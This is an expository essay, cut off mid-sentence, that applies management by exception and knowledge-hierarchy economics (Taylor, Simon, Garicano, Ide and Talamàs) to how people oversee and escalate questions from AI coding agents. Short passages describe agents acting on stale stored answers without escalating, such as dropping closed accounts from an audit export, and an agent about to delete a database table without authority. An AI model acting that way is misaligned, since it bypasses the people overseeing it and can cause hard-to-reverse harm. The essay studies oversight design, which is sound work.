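# Management by exception and knowledge hierarchies as models for overseeing AI agents

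## Why organizations send only the exceptions upward

In management by exception, subordinates settle routine cases themselves and pass only the unusual ones to a superior, to save the superior's time. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) explains that knowledge is held by people with limited working hours, and that organizations make better use of those hours by giving routine tasks to those who know less. Software developers now use much the same arrangement to run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multistep tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), describes an agent as a model plus instructions and tools, inside software that lets it execute tasks on someone's behalf.

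Take a programmer who has five coding agents at work on one product. Shortly after ten in the morning two of them stop. One is writing an export of customer records, and it asks whether to include people who have closed their accounts. The other is tidying a database and asks to delete a table that no program seems to use. The remaining three carry on. Both stopped agents stand idle until an answer comes, and whichever question the programmer takes first, the other one waits. (Models of when an agent should ask a busy person deal with that choice.)

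At least one commercial product already has a screen for overseeing agents by exception. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* introduces a single list of all the coding agents a person has running. The company's documentation shows them under the headings "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", with the latest status or question on each row, so the person can step in only where an agent needs something.

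Each of the two questions is an escalation: the agent passes a case, a question or a proposed action to someone above it. The export is also an underspecified task, one whose instructions leave out something the agent needs, such as a preference or a limit. The number of agents that the programmer can serve in this way is the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes that term from 1970s research on human managers and applies it to the number of agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. It gives no single figure, since the answer depends on the goal, the field and the weight given to cost against reliability. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) of OpenAI report that most of their engineers could comfortably run only three to five sessions of Codex, the company's coding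 agent. Past that number, productivity fell and people forgot which session was doing what. This is a team's account of its own habits, not a measurement.

### The exception principle

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor gave the practice an early name, the "exception principle". *Shop Management* (Taylor 1911, first published in 1903) describes the manager of a large business who is flooded with letters and reports and thinks he should initial every one to keep in touch with the whole firm. Taylor wanted the manager to receive only condensed reports that always include comparisons. An assistant should read these first and mark every departure from past averages or from the standards, whether unusually good or unusually bad. The manager could then review the entire business in a few minutes and use the remaining time to consider broad policy and study the character and fitness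 of the important people under him.

Taylor's version needs a standard, because an assistant can mark a departure only where somebody has already defined what is normal. Taylor introduces the principle right after complaining that firms suffer enormous losses by not keeping standards for small details. His version also relies on someone other than the worker to notice exceptions. An agent that stops to ask a question has to notice the exception in its own work, which is much more demanding.

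Twenty years later, Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, worked by this principle. He wrote in 1924 that routine details "never get up to us" and added, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*).

By the middle of the century, the accounts department had taken over the work of Taylor's assistant. In 1954, the American social scientist Herbert Simon and several colleagues published a study of the controller's department, which keeps a firm's internal accounts, in seven organizations. Jonaityte and Warglien recount in *Attention and organizations* that the study distinguished two uses of the same figures. Managers read them as a score card, to learn whether they were doing well or badly, and also to find out which problems to look into. The second use applies the exception principle, because an unusual figure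 draws a superior's attention to a part of the firm that would not otherwise have received it.

### Simon on attention

Taylor and Sloan described the practice without much theory. Simon supplied the theory in a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. He began with his neighbors, who bought their daughter two rabbits and ended up with many more. A place is rich in rabbits when it has many of them relative to the lettuce available for them to eat, which means it is also short of lettuce. More generally, a surplus of anything means a shortage of whatever it consumes.

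Information takes up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information creates a shortage of attention, and an organization has to allocate attention much as it allocates money. Simon also argued that most of the cost of a piece of information falls on the recipient. To illustrate this, he suggested that friends work out what their daily newspaper cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. A sender who considers only the cost of producing and transmitting a message will therefore send too many messages.

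His example of the mistake was a Foreign Office whose teleprinters fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. Caulfield (2018) reproduces the story in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*. The ministry switched to much faster line printers, although the teleprinters had never been the bottleneck, and apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the Foreign Minister, could read the larger volume.

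Simon drew from this a test for any new unit that handles information, whether a computer or an office full of people. The unit lightens the load on the rest of the organization only if it "absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces", or, in his shorter version, "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, a management essay that cites the talk by page, gives two ways to pass the test. The unit can receive and store material that someone else would otherwise have to receive, or it can turn its input into output that takes fewer hours to read. Simon thought designers should start from how much information a system will let other people skip, though they usually start from what it will supply.

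The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who sat on the same panel, had reservations. In his account, attention involves noticing something unfamiliar, keeping track of it, working out what it resembles, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. Most of these steps draw on memory. As Caulfield summarizes the point, an organization therefore needs some redundancy, so that relevant information is not lost at a single narrow filter. This objection applies directly to management by exception, because whoever does the filtering determines what the superior can know. A superior who has seen only exceptions for a year arguably has a poor sense of what an ordinary case looks like. *Information and Attention* offers a partial remedy. Leaders can leave most problems to the people closest to them, provided those people know when to ask for help, but leaders should still go regularly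 to watch the work.

### Applying the test to an agent

Simon's test can be applied numerically by measuring information in the minutes it takes to deal with. Suppose an agent takes over a job that would have taken the programmer 60 minutes. The programmer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, 8 minutes answering two questions, and 20 minutes reading the result. That adds up to 33 minutes, so the agent saves the programmer 27. If the agent instead asks six questions and produces twice as much to read, the programmer spends 5 + 24 + 40 = 69 minutes, which is 9 more than the job would have taken without the agent, even though the agent did all of it correctly.

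In general, write *W* for the minutes the job would have taken by hand, *i* for the instructions, *q* for the number of questions, *a* for the minutes each answer takes and *r* for the reading. The agent passes the test when

*W* − (*i* + *qa* + *r*) > 0.

Reading the agent's output usually takes the most time. If the instructions and two questions take a fixed 13 minutes, the agent passes as long as its output takes less than 47 minutes to check. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says he was at first doubtful about running several agents at once because he could only review their output so fast, and even one was hard to keep up with.

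If a share *p* of the results is useless and the programmer has to do those jobs by hand, the expected saving falls to (1 − *p*)*W* − (*i* + *qa* + *r*). In the example with 33 minutes of attention, a failure rate of 25 percent cuts the saving from 27 minutes to 12, and a rate of 45 percent eliminates it.

Simon's test counts only information "previously received by others", so an agent relieves nobody by doing work that nobody would have done. Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe Symphony, a system that gives every open item on a team's task list its own agent. On some teams the number of accepted code changes rose by 500 percent in the first three weeks, partly because it had become so easy to try out speculative ideas. If a team used to accept three changes a day and read each for 20 minutes, a sixfold rise would increase its reading time from one hour a day to six at the same level of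 care. The extra changes may well be worth having, but by Simon's test the agents have increased the demand on the team's attention.

A team in that position can make each change quicker to read or read fewer changes, and OpenAI's engineers did both. Symphony's agents hand over a review packet that includes a video of the new feature at work, which makes the packet a condenser in Simon's sense. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes another project at the company, where people may review a change but do not have to. Other agents do nearly all of the checking, and most of the routine clean-up changes take a person less than a minute. This points to a gap in the test, which measures attention but does not measure errors, so an agent whose work nobody reads passes with the highest possible score.

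The same quantities give a rough limit on the span of control. If an agent works alone for *T* minutes on each job and then waits while a person spends *c* minutes on it, one person can keep at most (*T* + *c*)/*c* such agents busy. With *c* at 33 minutes, agents that run for two hours allow a span of four. Runs of six hours, which Lopopolo reports seeing regularly, would allow eleven. Both figures assume that the agents take turns. If two stop at the same moment, as in the programmer's morning, the real number is lower.

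### The agent as worker, the person as solver

Economists already have models of this kind of organization. In the ones that Ide and Talamàs build on, people with different amounts of knowledge meet problems of varying difficulty. Anyone who cannot solve a problem can ask someone who knows more, which takes some of that person's time. The less knowledgeable then become "workers", who meet each problem first, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who handle what the workers cannot. Much of what solvers know is tacit, meaning that they cannot write it down as rules in advance, so a worker has to bring them the actual problem.

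The proposal is to put the AI agent in the worker's place and the person in the solver's. The agent handles the routine steps alone and escalates the rest to the person, whose attention is scarce, as expert time is in the firm. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant relative to human time, so human time limits what people and AI can produce together. Their framework also allows the reverse, with an AI advising a human worker.

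Engineers have reached a similar view. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource", and lists escalating to a person only when a decision needs judgment among its agents' abilities. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that giving commands stops working once agents run continuously and in large numbers, because no supervisor can review every decision. An escalation policy takes the place of commands, with criteria for when an agent should pause and when it should go ahead. Setting these criteria means weighing the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk that an agent acting alone makes an irreversible error.

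The economic models fit the oversight of AI agents well enough to be useful, with one important difference. In the models, a worker asks for help only when a problem is too hard. Agents also stop for other reasons, and the person who responds may supply skill, knowledge of what is wanted, or permission.

The models describe cases where an agent lacks the skill to solve a problem. For example, one of the programmer's three other agents might be unable to find the cause of a crash, while the programmer, who has known the system for years, sees it quickly. Only somebody more capable than the agent at that particular problem can help, and agents should need such help less often as they improve. The failure also tends to be easy to notice, because the program still crashes.

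Even the best programmer could not tell from the code whether people with closed accounts belong in the export, because only whoever asked for it knows. That person may know far less about programming than the agent does. Lopopolo ran into this problem at the start of the project, when progress was slow because the team had underspecified the agents' environment, not because Codex was incapable. The agent had no access to agreements reached in a chat thread or held only in people's heads, so the team wrote them into the project's files, where every later run could find them. That works for preferences people already have. But Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's account of a conversation with the developers, reports that users often could not specify a complex task precisely in advance, so the agent had to draw up a plan and ask for approval before it began. Part of the intent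 took shape only when somebody had to answer. Missing intent is also harder to notice than missing skill, because an agent that guesses wrong about the closed accounts still produces an export that runs without errors.

Needing permission is a different reason to ask. An agent about to delete the table is able to do so, and may be right that nothing uses it, but it lacks the authority because a deletion is hard to reverse. A fixed rule such as "stop before deleting any data" can trigger the request, so the agent need not recognize that anything is unusual. Whoever runs the system chooses how many such rules to impose. The Symphony specification, published by Kotliarskyi and colleagues, leaves that choice open, allowing a high-trust setup in some places and stricter approvals in others. A more skilled agent still needs permission, although its skill may persuade people to grant more of it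 beforehand. The programmer can approve the deletion in a second, but finding out whether to approve it may take twenty minutes, and the programmer may well know less about the table than the agent does.

A single escalation can involve all of these, since the request to delete the table is partly a question of whether anybody still wants the data. The economists' version of management by exception began with Garicano's model of who should know what, which covers only skill.

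## Garicano's model of who should know what

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, asked how a group of people should divide up knowledge when both learning and asking someone else take effort. Everyone in the model starts out the same. A person who produces faces one problem per unit of working time, and makes one unit of output if they solve it and none if they fail. Adding workers who lack the necessary knowledge does not help. In an example from Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, ten workers who do not know how to program a robot will fail just as one would.

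Garicano arranges problems along a line from the most common to the rarest. A problem's position on the line is *z*, and its frequency is the density *f*(*z*), which falls as *z* rises. Learning costs *c* per unit of length anywhere on the line, so learning everything from the start up to *z* costs *cz* and lets a person solve a share *F*(*z*) of the problems that come up.

Someone who works alone should keep learning until the next problem is too rare to justify the effort, which happens where *f*(*z*) = *c*. In a convenient special case, the frequencies fall exponentially, *f*(*z*) = λ exp(−λ*z*). A large λ means a few common problems make up most of the work, so λ measures how predictable the work is. With λ = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the lone worker stops at *z* = 2.3 and solves 90 percent of problems. Subtracting 0.23 for learning leaves a net output of 0.67.

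The other 10 percent come up too rarely for each worker to learn how to fix them. But a fault that each worker meets once a year comes up about once a week among fifty workers, so it may be worthwhile for someone to learn how to fix it, provided the others can ask that person for help.

### What it costs to ask

A hierarchy helps when knowledge is tacit and problems are hard to sort beforehand. Workers who fail to solve a problem then learn only that the answer lies outside what they know. Their best course is to ask someone with somewhat rarer knowledge, and then someone with rarer knowledge still, until someone solves the problem or success becomes too unlikely to justify another attempt. If problems were easy to sort, nobody would need a hierarchy, because workers could send each one straight to the right specialist, as people take an illness to a doctor and a contract to a lawyer. Garicano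 and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, observe that such specialization often needs no organization, because specialists can sell their services in the market.

The helping cost, *h*, is the time a helper spends on each request. Garicano assumes that the worker who asks loses no time. The helper spends *h* even without knowing the answer, because it takes time to understand a question and realize one can't answer it. For example, a programmer who investigates a database table for twenty minutes and still cannot tell whether anybody needs it has spent the full *h*. The helping cost is less than 1, which means that explaining a solution takes less time than carrying out the work.

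The model applies the same *h* to every problem, although *h* is probably higher for the exceptions. In Garicano and Prat's related model of the technical language that colleagues share, the best language has precise words for frequent events and vaguer ones for unusual events. The unusual events are the ones passed up the hierarchy, so people have the least precise words for the cases they need to discuss.

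These rules determine how many solvers an organization needs. Call the workers layer 0 and the solvers above them layers 1, 2 and so on, and let *Z* with a subscript stand for all the knowledge held up to that layer. The number of people in layer *i* must be

*n*ᵢ = *h* × [1 − *F*(*Z*ᵢ₋₁)] × *n*₀.

Layer *i* needs *h* units of time for every problem that the layers below leave unsolved. If 1,000 workers leave 430 of 1,000 problems unsolved and each of these problems takes 0.2 units of time, the first layer needs 86 solvers.

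For the first layer of solvers, the bracket is the escalation rate. Dividing the number of workers by the number of solvers gives the span of control, and the formula becomes an identity:

span of control × escalation rate × helping cost = 1.

The identity is simple accounting, so it holds however well or badly an organization is designed, as long as the solvers are fully occupied. If each agent finishes a task in an hour and escalates one task in five, and each escalation takes a person six minutes, then *h* is 0.1, the escalation rate is 0.2, and one person can serve 50 agents. The 50 agents produce ten questions an hour, which take one person the full hour to answer.

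### The four results

Garicano shows that an organization wastes time or learning unless people specialize, their knowledge does not overlap, the bottom layer handles the common problems, and each layer is smaller than the one below.

In the model, people specialize completely, either in producing or in solving problems for others, and only one class of people produces. This is because the last hour of helping is worth as much as the first. If it is worthwhile for a knowledgeable person to give up one hour of production to answer questions, it is worthwhile to give up every hour.

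A solver's knowledge does not overlap with that of the workers below, because the solver never sees a problem they can handle. Learning to solve such problems would cost *c* and produce nothing. This is a strong conclusion, and in a simplified version of the model Garicano and Prat instead assume that the manager knows everything the workers know, since a manager may need that background to solve harder problems. Economists call this nested knowledge.

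Management by exception follows from a swapping argument. Suppose the workers know a stretch of the line that accounts for 2 percent of all problems, and the solvers know an equally long stretch that accounts for 5 percent. If the two groups swap stretches, learning costs stay the same because everybody still learns the same length, and output stays the same because the two groups together can still solve the same problems. But of every 1,000 problems, the workers now pass up 20 from these stretches instead of 50, which frees 6 units of solvers' time at *h* = 0.2. A swap like this saves solvers' time whenever they know something more common than what the workers know, so the best arrangement puts the most common problems at the bottom and rarer ones at each step up.

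The swapping argument depends only on how often problems occur. In the model, every unsolved problem reduces output by one unit, which does not fit an agent about to delete a table. Deletions may come up every day, and a wrong one may do far more harm than an unfinished task. An operator has good reason to send common but dangerous decisions upward as well, though the swapping argument would leave them at the lowest level.

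The pyramid comes from the time constraint. Each layer solves some of the problems that reach it, so the next layer receives fewer problems and needs fewer people. The first layer of solvers is smaller than the workforce because workers pass on only some of their problems and because *h* is less than 1.

### The span of control and the escalation rate

The exponential case has an exact solution when the organization can add as many layers as it likes. Take away the commonest problems, however many, and the frequencies of the rest still follow the same exponential pattern. Every layer of solvers therefore faces the same choice and learns the same length, *z*₁, while the workers learn *z*₀. Let *K* be the average cost of getting an escalated problem solved. A worker should keep learning until a little more knowledge costs as much as the escalations it prevents:

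*c* = λ exp(−λ*z*₀) *K*.

A solver spends only *h* units of time on each problem and so applies the same knowledge to 1/*h* problems per unit of time. The cost of learning per problem is then *hc*, and the solver should stop where

*hc* = λ exp(−λ*z*₁) *K*.

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the fraction of their problems that workers pass on is 1/*h* times the fraction that solvers pass on. Together with the time constraint, this gives a span of control of *s* = exp(λ*z*₁). The same ratio holds between each layer of solvers and the next.

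What remains is a budget. Since everybody starts out identical, everybody must end up with the same net output, *w*. The one unit of output from a solved problem has to pay for the worker's time, the worker's learning and the expected cost of help, and the cost of help covers the same items one layer up:

1 = *w* + *cz*₀ + exp(−λ*z*₀)*K*

*K* = *h*(*w* + *cz*₁) + exp(−λ*z*₁)*K*.

Solving the four equations gives

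*s* = λ/*c* − ln *h*

escalation rate = 1/[*h*(λ/*c* − ln *h*)].

With the lone worker's numbers, λ = 1 and *c* = 0.1, and a helping cost of 0.2, the span is 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 and the escalation rate is 43 percent. Out of 1,000 problems, the workers solve 569 and pass 431 up. The first layer of solvers solves 394 of those and passes 37 up, and the next layer solves 34 of the 37. For every 1,000 workers, the organization needs 86 solvers in the first layer and 7 in the next.

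Net output is 0.82 per person, against 0.67 for the lone worker. Most of the gain comes from reduced learning, which takes up 0.10 of output per person instead of 0.23, because hardly anyone has to know how to solve the rare problems. About 91 percent of the people produce, and somebody eventually solves every problem they meet, so gross output is 0.91 per person, barely above the lone worker's 0.90.

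A programmer with several agents has nobody further up to ask, which corresponds to an organization with only one layer of solvers. With the same costs, that organization has a span of 13, an escalation rate of 39 percent and a net output of 0.80, so most of the benefit remains. These figures are based on the assumption that an hour of a worker's time is worth as much as an hour of a solver's. That assumption is reasonable for identical people but not when the solver is a programmer and the worker is software, and economic models with AI in the hierarchy drop it.

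### Easier asking and more capable agents

The formulas show what happens when a cost changes. Each row below changes one thing in the example, except the last, which halves both costs.

| Case | Span of control | Escalation rate | Net output per person | Net output alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, *c* = 0.1, *h* = 0.2 | 11.6 | 43% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Helping cost halved (*h* = 0.1) | 12.3 | 81% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
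| Learning cost halved (*c* = 0.05) | 21.6 | 23% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Less predictable work (λ = 0.5) | 6.6 | 76% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Both costs halved | 22.3 | 45% | 0.91 | 0.80 |

When the helping cost *h* is halved, workers should learn less and ask more, because their knowledge is useful mainly for saving solvers' time, and each question now takes less of it. Workers should now pass on four problems in five, and the extra questions use up nearly all the time saved by quicker answers. If workers asked only as often as before, each solver could serve 23 of them instead of 11.6. With these numbers, once *h* falls to about 0.08, workers should learn nothing and pass on every problem.

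When learning gets easier, workers instead learn more, the escalation rate falls by nearly half, and the span almost doubles. Garicano and Prat use this contrast to distinguish two kinds of information technology that people usually treat as one. Company-wide planning software makes knowledge easier to acquire and gives workers more discretion, while wireless communication makes help easier to get and gives them less. Garicano and Prat see this as a challenge to the common view that better information technology always flattens organizations and gives power to the people at the bottom.

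For AI agents, *h* falls when a person can answer faster, for instance because the agent sends a short summary, the relevant lines of code and a proposed answer with its question. *c* falls when it becomes easier to equip the agent to handle more problems itself, for instance through a more capable underlying model or project notes that are easier to maintain. Each agent should ask more often when *h* falls and less often when *c* falls. A fall in *h* leaves the agent's existing skills unchanged, but the operator can write less guidance in advance and let agents stop and ask at a lower level of doubt.

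So the escalation rate alone is a poor measure of progress. Halving either cost raises net output to 0.88, but the rate nearly doubles in one case and nearly halves in the other. When both costs fall, the rate barely changes, although each person oversees almost twice as many agents. A company whose rate stays at 45 percent might have improved a great deal or not at all.

More capable agents do not give the solver free time either, unless the number of agents stays fixed. By the identity, a fully occupied solver answers 1/*h* questions per unit of time, which is five in the original example and still five after the learning cost has halved. Each agent asks less often, but the solver has more agents. The questions also concern rarer and presumably harder problems, since the agents now settle the easier ones themselves.

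A lower λ represents less predictable work. When λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the first unit of knowledge covers 39 percent of problems instead of 63. Learning in advance is less useful, so workers learn less and meet more problems they cannot solve. The share of problems they escalate rises to 76 percent, and one solver can serve fewer than seven workers. The hierarchy still becomes more valuable, because less predictable work hurts a person working alone even more. The gain from organizing rises from 0.15 to 0.27 per person. A team that moves its agents from routine maintenance to an unfamiliar system should therefore expect to supervise fewer of them, with more interruptions from each.

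### Other theories of hierarchy

Economists have also explained layers of managers without relying on management by exception. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treats managers as processors of limited capacity who turn incoming information into a decision. He judges an organization by how many processors it uses and how long the decision takes. If adding a number takes one minute, one person adds up eight numbers in eight minutes. Two people need five minutes, four to add half the numbers each and one to combine the totals. Four people need four minutes. Garicano and Prat explain that in the fastest arrangements even the top manager works on raw data, because waiting for subordinates' reports would waste time.

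Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, start from the time it takes people to absorb what others send them. People can cut that time by specializing in one type of information, and they hand tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded. In this model, new data keep arriving and the organization tries to keep up, so the resulting structure looks more like an ordinary company chart than Radner's does. An earlier version of *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* draws the same distinction between finishing one task sooner and handling a faster stream of tasks, and adding managers can achieve either. In the later version, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) add that information goes out of date while an organization works on it, which is a disadvantage for larger organizations.

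In these theories, information moves up in condensed form whether or not anything is wrong. In Garicano's model, workers pass up only the problems they can't solve. People who supervise agents use both methods. A morning summary of what twenty agents did overnight fits Radner's model, with its weaknesses of delay and lost detail. When an agent stops to ask a question, it fits Garicano's, but the supervisor doesn't see the cases where no agent stopped.

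Team theory, an older approach that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, has its own version of management by exception. Members act independently while things look normal and call an emergency meeting when any of them observes something abnormal. The meeting has a fixed cost, and the designer chooses which observations justify it. This suits an alarm that concerns everybody, such as a security breach, better than one worker's difficult problem. Garicano and Prat think team theory's main weakness is that it leaves the cost of communicating outside the model, whereas in the knowledge hierarchy that cost determines the result.

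### What the model assumes

The results depend on several assumptions that are easy to miss:

- Everyone wants the organization to succeed, so no worker hides a failure or bluffs.
- A worker who cannot solve a problem knows it.
- A solver does not tire, and gives the hundredth question the same attention as the first.
- Questions arrive in a steady flow, so no solver sits idle and no question has to wait.
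- No problem ever comes up twice.

The last of these follows from how the model works, while evidence about agents and reviewers bears on the others. In the model, problems are points on a continuous line, and the chance of drawing exactly the same point again is zero. Communication therefore involves no learning, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note. A solver's explanation lets the worker produce, but it is never useful again. Workers can learn to solve more problems only by studying beforehand.

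Human workers remember some of what their superiors tell them, but the software around a system of AI agents can store an answer and supply it to every agent.

### Problems that come back

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how people and agents work together, gives the example of a five-hundred-person organization whose chatbot answers about 70 percent of employees' questions adequately and passes the rest to experts. One employee asks whether parental leave covers adoption. The bot cannot answer, someone in human resources replies by email, and three weeks later another employee asks the same thing. Under the proposal, the bot sends the expert the question with a few possible answers to choose from, and the software saves the reply in the bot's knowledge base so that the next employee gets an answer immediately.

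Suppose half of the escalated problems in the worked example repeat earlier ones. With the answers on file, the escalation rate falls from 43 to about 22 percent. By the identity, the span then rises from 11.6 to about 23, even if the agents' ability and the time per answer stay the same. The gain grows with the number of agents because they all share each stored answer. In Garicano's firm, each worker has to learn a solution separately, so it is worth learning only if that worker meets the problem often. With a thousand agents, it may be worth storing an answer that each would need only once a year.

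Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, built this kind of memory into an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published research result while a person checked in once a day. Software wakes the agent at intervals, and each time the agent reads a file of "standing decisions", which holds the person's earlier answers. Over 211 of these wakes, the agent escalated 25 times. More capable models can also pass solutions down to the cheaper models that do the routine work. In three sessions, the cheaper models had left a training job running at 958 seconds per step without diagnosing the problem. A more capable model then gave one worker new directions every half hour, which cut the time to 180 seconds, and afterwards the recipe worked without a stronger model. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof. There was no comparison run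 without the file, so nobody can tell how many questions the standing decisions saved.

*Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes a comparable arrangement at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Vigil, a customer support agent, follows conversations after a human analyst has joined. When Vigil cannot answer a customer's question, it waits for the analyst's answer and stores it. In June 2025 a machine failed and the automatic procedure for moving customers' services elsewhere did not run. Engineers told the first affected customer about a manual workaround. When another customer reported the same fault later that day, Vigil supplied the workaround before an analyst stepped in.

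In a sample of 300 conversations, Vigil correctly answered 59 percent of the questions it attempted when it used the AI model that ByteDance runs in practice. The same model without the stored knowledge scored 15 percent. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the stored knowledge raised accuracy from 39 to 62 percent, so Vigil still got about two in five questions wrong with either model. These gains overstate the effect of reusing answers, because the plain models had no ByteDance material to work from and Vigil also learns from documents that analysts share. Another AI model judged which answers were correct. Still, without stored answers, Vigil would have had to send the second customer back to an analyst.

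Part of the improvement came from correcting or deleting stored answers. An agent compares what Vigil told a customer with what the analyst said afterwards. If the two differ slightly, the agent adds the missing circumstances to the stored entry. If Vigil was completely wrong, the agent deletes the entry. Without this review, accuracy with ByteDance's model was 41 percent instead of 59. According to Liu and colleagues, the entries that mislead Vigil may be out of date, too specific to generalize, or unsuited to the new question.

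Suppose the programmer's export of customer records was for a sales campaign. The programmer told the agent to leave out people with closed accounts, and the system stored the answer. A month later, another agent prepares an export for an audit, which needs every customer. It finds the stored answer and leaves out the closed accounts without asking, because the question appears settled. Reusing the answer has prevented an escalation that should have happened and broken the assumption that a worker knows when it has failed.

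Experiments on agents that draw on stored experience show the same weakness. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that coding agents solved without memory but failed with it, in some cases because a stored case resembled the new one only superficially and introduced assumptions that did not hold. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems on the histories of real software projects, found that agents tended to follow a stored solution without checking it against the new task. Their most common mistake was to apply the solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, often after finding the right files. Another mistake, adopting a solution whose assumptions did not fit the new case, was more frequent when the stored material was relevant to the task than in the benchmark's other conditions, so better search does not remove the danger. Most of the stored material came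 from earlier work on code rather than from a supervisor's answers, but agents seem at least as likely to accept a supervisor's answer unchecked, because it carries a person's authority.

Turning several answers into a general rule saves space but adds another chance for error. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents drew lessons from groups of past episodes that had different underlying structures. In Garicano's model, a problem's place on the line determines what kind of problem it is. In practice, someone has to decide whether two cases are the same, which can take as much judgment as answering the original question. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems generally supply past experience without testing whether its assumptions still hold, although neither similarity to the current case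 nor earlier success guarantees that they do.

Whether to reuse an answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If asking the programmer again takes six minutes and fixing a wrong export takes two hours, reuse saves time only when fewer than one stored answer in twenty is wrong for the new case. The limit is usually stricter for permissions, because consent to delete one table is little evidence of consent to delete the next. Nijkamp and colleagues reserved a class of decisions for the person alone, and nine such decisions came up during the ten days.

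A narrower remedy is to store the question but not the answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed agents through a series of puzzle games. In one game, the action that brought two markers together on the fourth level had the reverse effect on the fifth. All three runs with Anthropic's Opus 5 model carried the old direction forward. The record of the fourth level could not have exposed the error, because the belief was true there. Two of the runs fixed it by rewriting their scripts to require the direction each time. The programmer could likewise make every new export require a choice between including closed accounts and leaving them out. The agents would ask as often as before, but each answer would take a second.

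## Economic models with AI in the hierarchy

In Garicano's model, everyone starts out alike, so one person's hour is worth as much as another's. In Ide and Talamàs's 2025 model, people differ in knowledge, and firms can also rent AI agents, which all have the same knowledge because they run the same AI model.

Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. Someone with knowledge *z* can solve any problem with difficulty below *z*, so *z* is also the share of problems they can solve alone. Firms have at most two layers. A worker who fails to solve a problem can ask a solver for help, which takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time. One solver can therefore serve 1/[*h*(1 − *z*)] workers with knowledge *z*, which is Garicano's identity with 1 − *z* as the escalation rate.

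An agent takes one unit of computing power and can do whatever a person with knowledge *a* can do. Computing power is abundant compared with human time, so there are more agents than people can help, though there is still more work than people and agents can do together. Some agents therefore work with nobody to ask, and each of these solves a share *a* of its problems. Competition between firms sets the rent of every agent at that amount. A supervisor with knowledge *s* raises each agent's output from *a* to *s*. Since human time is the scarce resource, the supervisor keeps the whole gain:

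earnings = (*s* − *a*)/[*h*(1 − *a*)].

No firm in this model uses one agent to help another, because if one agent can't solve a problem, none of them can. The agents' supervisors are the most knowledgeable people in the economy, and every human solver knows at least as much as the agents do.

### Who supervises whom

Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if its agents have as much knowledge as someone who would be a worker in an economy without AI, and advanced if they have as much as someone who would be a solver. They also distinguish autonomous agents, which can take on work themselves, from agents that can only give advice.

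Basic autonomous agents take over routine work. The most knowledgeable people stop helping human workers and supervise agents instead. Some former workers replace them in answering workers' questions, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before. Advanced autonomous agents can do routine work too, but they also answer questions from the least knowledgeable workers. They replace the less knowledgeable people who answered questions, and those people return to routine work. If agents can only advise, they help the least knowledgeable workers, and nobody supervises the agents.

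Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a helping cost of 0.5, and agents that solve either 42.5 or 85 percent of problems. Under those conditions the model implies the following earnings, where 1 is the value of a solved problem:

| Case | Person who can solve nothing alone | Person who can solve 98% alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.45 |
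| Basic, autonomous | 0.27 | 1.93 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| Basic, advice only | 0.43 | 1.41 |
| Advanced, advice only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Autonomous agents most benefit people who know a lot, because those people can apply their knowledge to many cheap workers. Agents that only advise most benefit people who know little, because the agents do not compete with them for routine work and the advice is free in the model, where surplus computing power has no other use. But total output is lower with agents that only advise, because the surplus sits idle. Ide and Talamàs therefore see a trade-off between output and equality in regulating AI autonomy.

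In the last column, when autonomous agents improve from 42.5 to 85 percent, the supervisor can serve about 13 of them instead of 3.5 but earns less, because the supervisor's lead over each agent shrinks from 55.5 percentage points to 13. By the earnings formula, this happens to every supervisor who does not know everything. A supervisor's span of control can therefore widen while their contribution shrinks.

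All of this assumes that knowledge is nested, so that people and agents can be ranked on a single scale. The programmer with five coding agents does not fit this assumption, because an agent may be the better programmer and still lack information about whether the sales office wants closed accounts in its export.

### When each side knows things the other does not

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) model knowledge as having two dimensions. They do not name the dimensions, but one could be technical skill and the other an understanding of the business. Every problem has a difficulty in each dimension, and solving it requires enough knowledge in both. The AI agent knows more than the person in one dimension and less in the other.

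Agents try each problem first and refer their failures to a person. The authors assume that a referral takes as much of the person's time as a new problem would. They do this deliberately, to remove the usual advantage of a hierarchy, which is that helping takes less time than doing the work. If *F*(*a*) is the share of problems the agent can solve, one person can keep up with

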